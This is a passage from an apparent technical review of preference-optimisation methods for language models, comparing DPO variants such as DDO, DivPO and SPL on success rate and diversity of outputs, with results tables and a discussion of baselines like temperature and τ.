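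For each pair of successful actions, the loss is lowest at the margin that produces this ratio. For a success paired with a failure, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Setting τ_H to twice τ_R also gives the reference an exponent of 0.5, but it does so for every possible answer, including nonsense, while DDO flattens the reference only among successful actions.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on navigation tasks, a puzzle game with changeable rules, and online shopping. All the methods in the table used the same recorded actions. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of valid attempts.

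| Average over three benchmarks | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO-style pairs, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO-style pairs, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DPO with ties, Rao-Kupper | 65% | 0.31 |
| DPO with ties, Davidson | 60% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DDO did best on both success and coverage. Choosing rare actions barely helped, and using ties lowered success without improving coverage. This was a harder test for DivPO than the task of inventing people, because the pairs came from a small set of recorded actions scored only as successes or failures.

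Coverage rises when a model succeeds more often, even if its successes are no more varied. Dividing average coverage by average success gives about 0.53 different strategies per successful attempt for DDO, 0.46 for DPO and 0.55 for the model before preference training. On this rough measure, DDO avoided most of DPO's narrowing but did not make successes more varied than they were before preference training. The extra routes were still useful for recovering from a changed action. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful navigation attempt, the model trained with DDO recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the one trained with DPO.

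### A larger τ, earlier stopping or a higher temperature

The next table shows which of the plain alternatives each paper tried in its main experiments, and whether it compared diversity at matched quality.

| | Other values of τ for DPO | Higher sampling temperature | Diversity at matched quality | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPL, Slocum and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| H-DPO, Omura and colleagues | Slightly smaller only | Yes | Yes, on MMLU-Pro | No |
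| DivPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | Yes | On the untrained model | Yes | No |
| Ties, Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No, KL only | No |
| DDO, Ko and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

A larger τ is the obvious alternative to a changed objective, since it also spreads out the optimum and needs no new method. Lanchantin and colleagues object that it also holds the model closer to a reference that people like less. When they varied τ for DPO in the story-word task, DivPO was at least as diverse as DPO at every level of quality. Slocum and colleagues kept τ at 0.1 in their main comparison, so their results show that a larger entropy weight works better than a higher temperature, but not that it works better than DPO with a larger τ.

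Raising DPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased its coverage from 0.31 to 0.39, nearly matching DDO's 0.40. Success fell only from 68% to 67%, a smaller loss than Ko and colleagues suggest when they describe this as gaining coverage by sacrificing success. DDO's main advantage was its higher success rate, 76%. These tasks require short actions, which may explain why a temperature of 1.5 reduced success so little, even though it ruins longer text.

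No study in the table tested earlier stopping. The closest evidence comes from the task of inventing people, where the researchers kept each run's checkpoint with the most valid answers. With fresh samples, that checkpoint was step 400 for DPO and step 350 for the most diverse DivPO run, so training length can't explain much of their gap in diversity. Stopping early may be enough in other settings. For example, SquaredPO improved on DPO's summaries mainly in runs longer than one epoch.

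The comparisons also lack an IPO baseline. The first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues predates IPO, but the five studies in the table came later. Most of these methods still set no limit on the margin for a clear preference with one label. It is unknown whether IPO with a well-chosen τ would keep as much variety as they do.

### When more variety makes answers worse

Like IPO's bound, a forward KL penalty keeps bad answers as well as unpopular good ones. With this penalty at τ = 0.1, an answer that 99% of people reject still appears about once in 90 samples. Reverse KL practically removes such an answer, which is an advantage for safety training.

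Sharpening can also correct labelling mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's dialogues, and that much of this is probably random error. If people really agree on a question and careless labelling produced a 63:37 split, a policy that reproduces the split repeats the error. Amplifying the majority then works like a vote among raters. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best with a setting between DPO's and proportional representation, and that quality fell when the entropy weight was too high.

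The best amount of variety also depends on the task. In experiments by Omura and colleagues, a lower entropy weight helped on school mathematics, where each problem has one answer. On programming problems, which have many valid solutions, a higher weight helped once the model had more than 100 attempts.

Of the three targets for DDO that Ko and colleagues compared on the navigation tasks, the default did best. It is a compromise between keeping the reference's ratios among successful actions and making all successful actions equally likely. This target gave 92% success and a coverage of 0.52, where coverage measures how many different strategies the model found. Keeping the reference's ratios gave 90% and 0.42, and making all successful actions equally likely gave 87% and 0.48.
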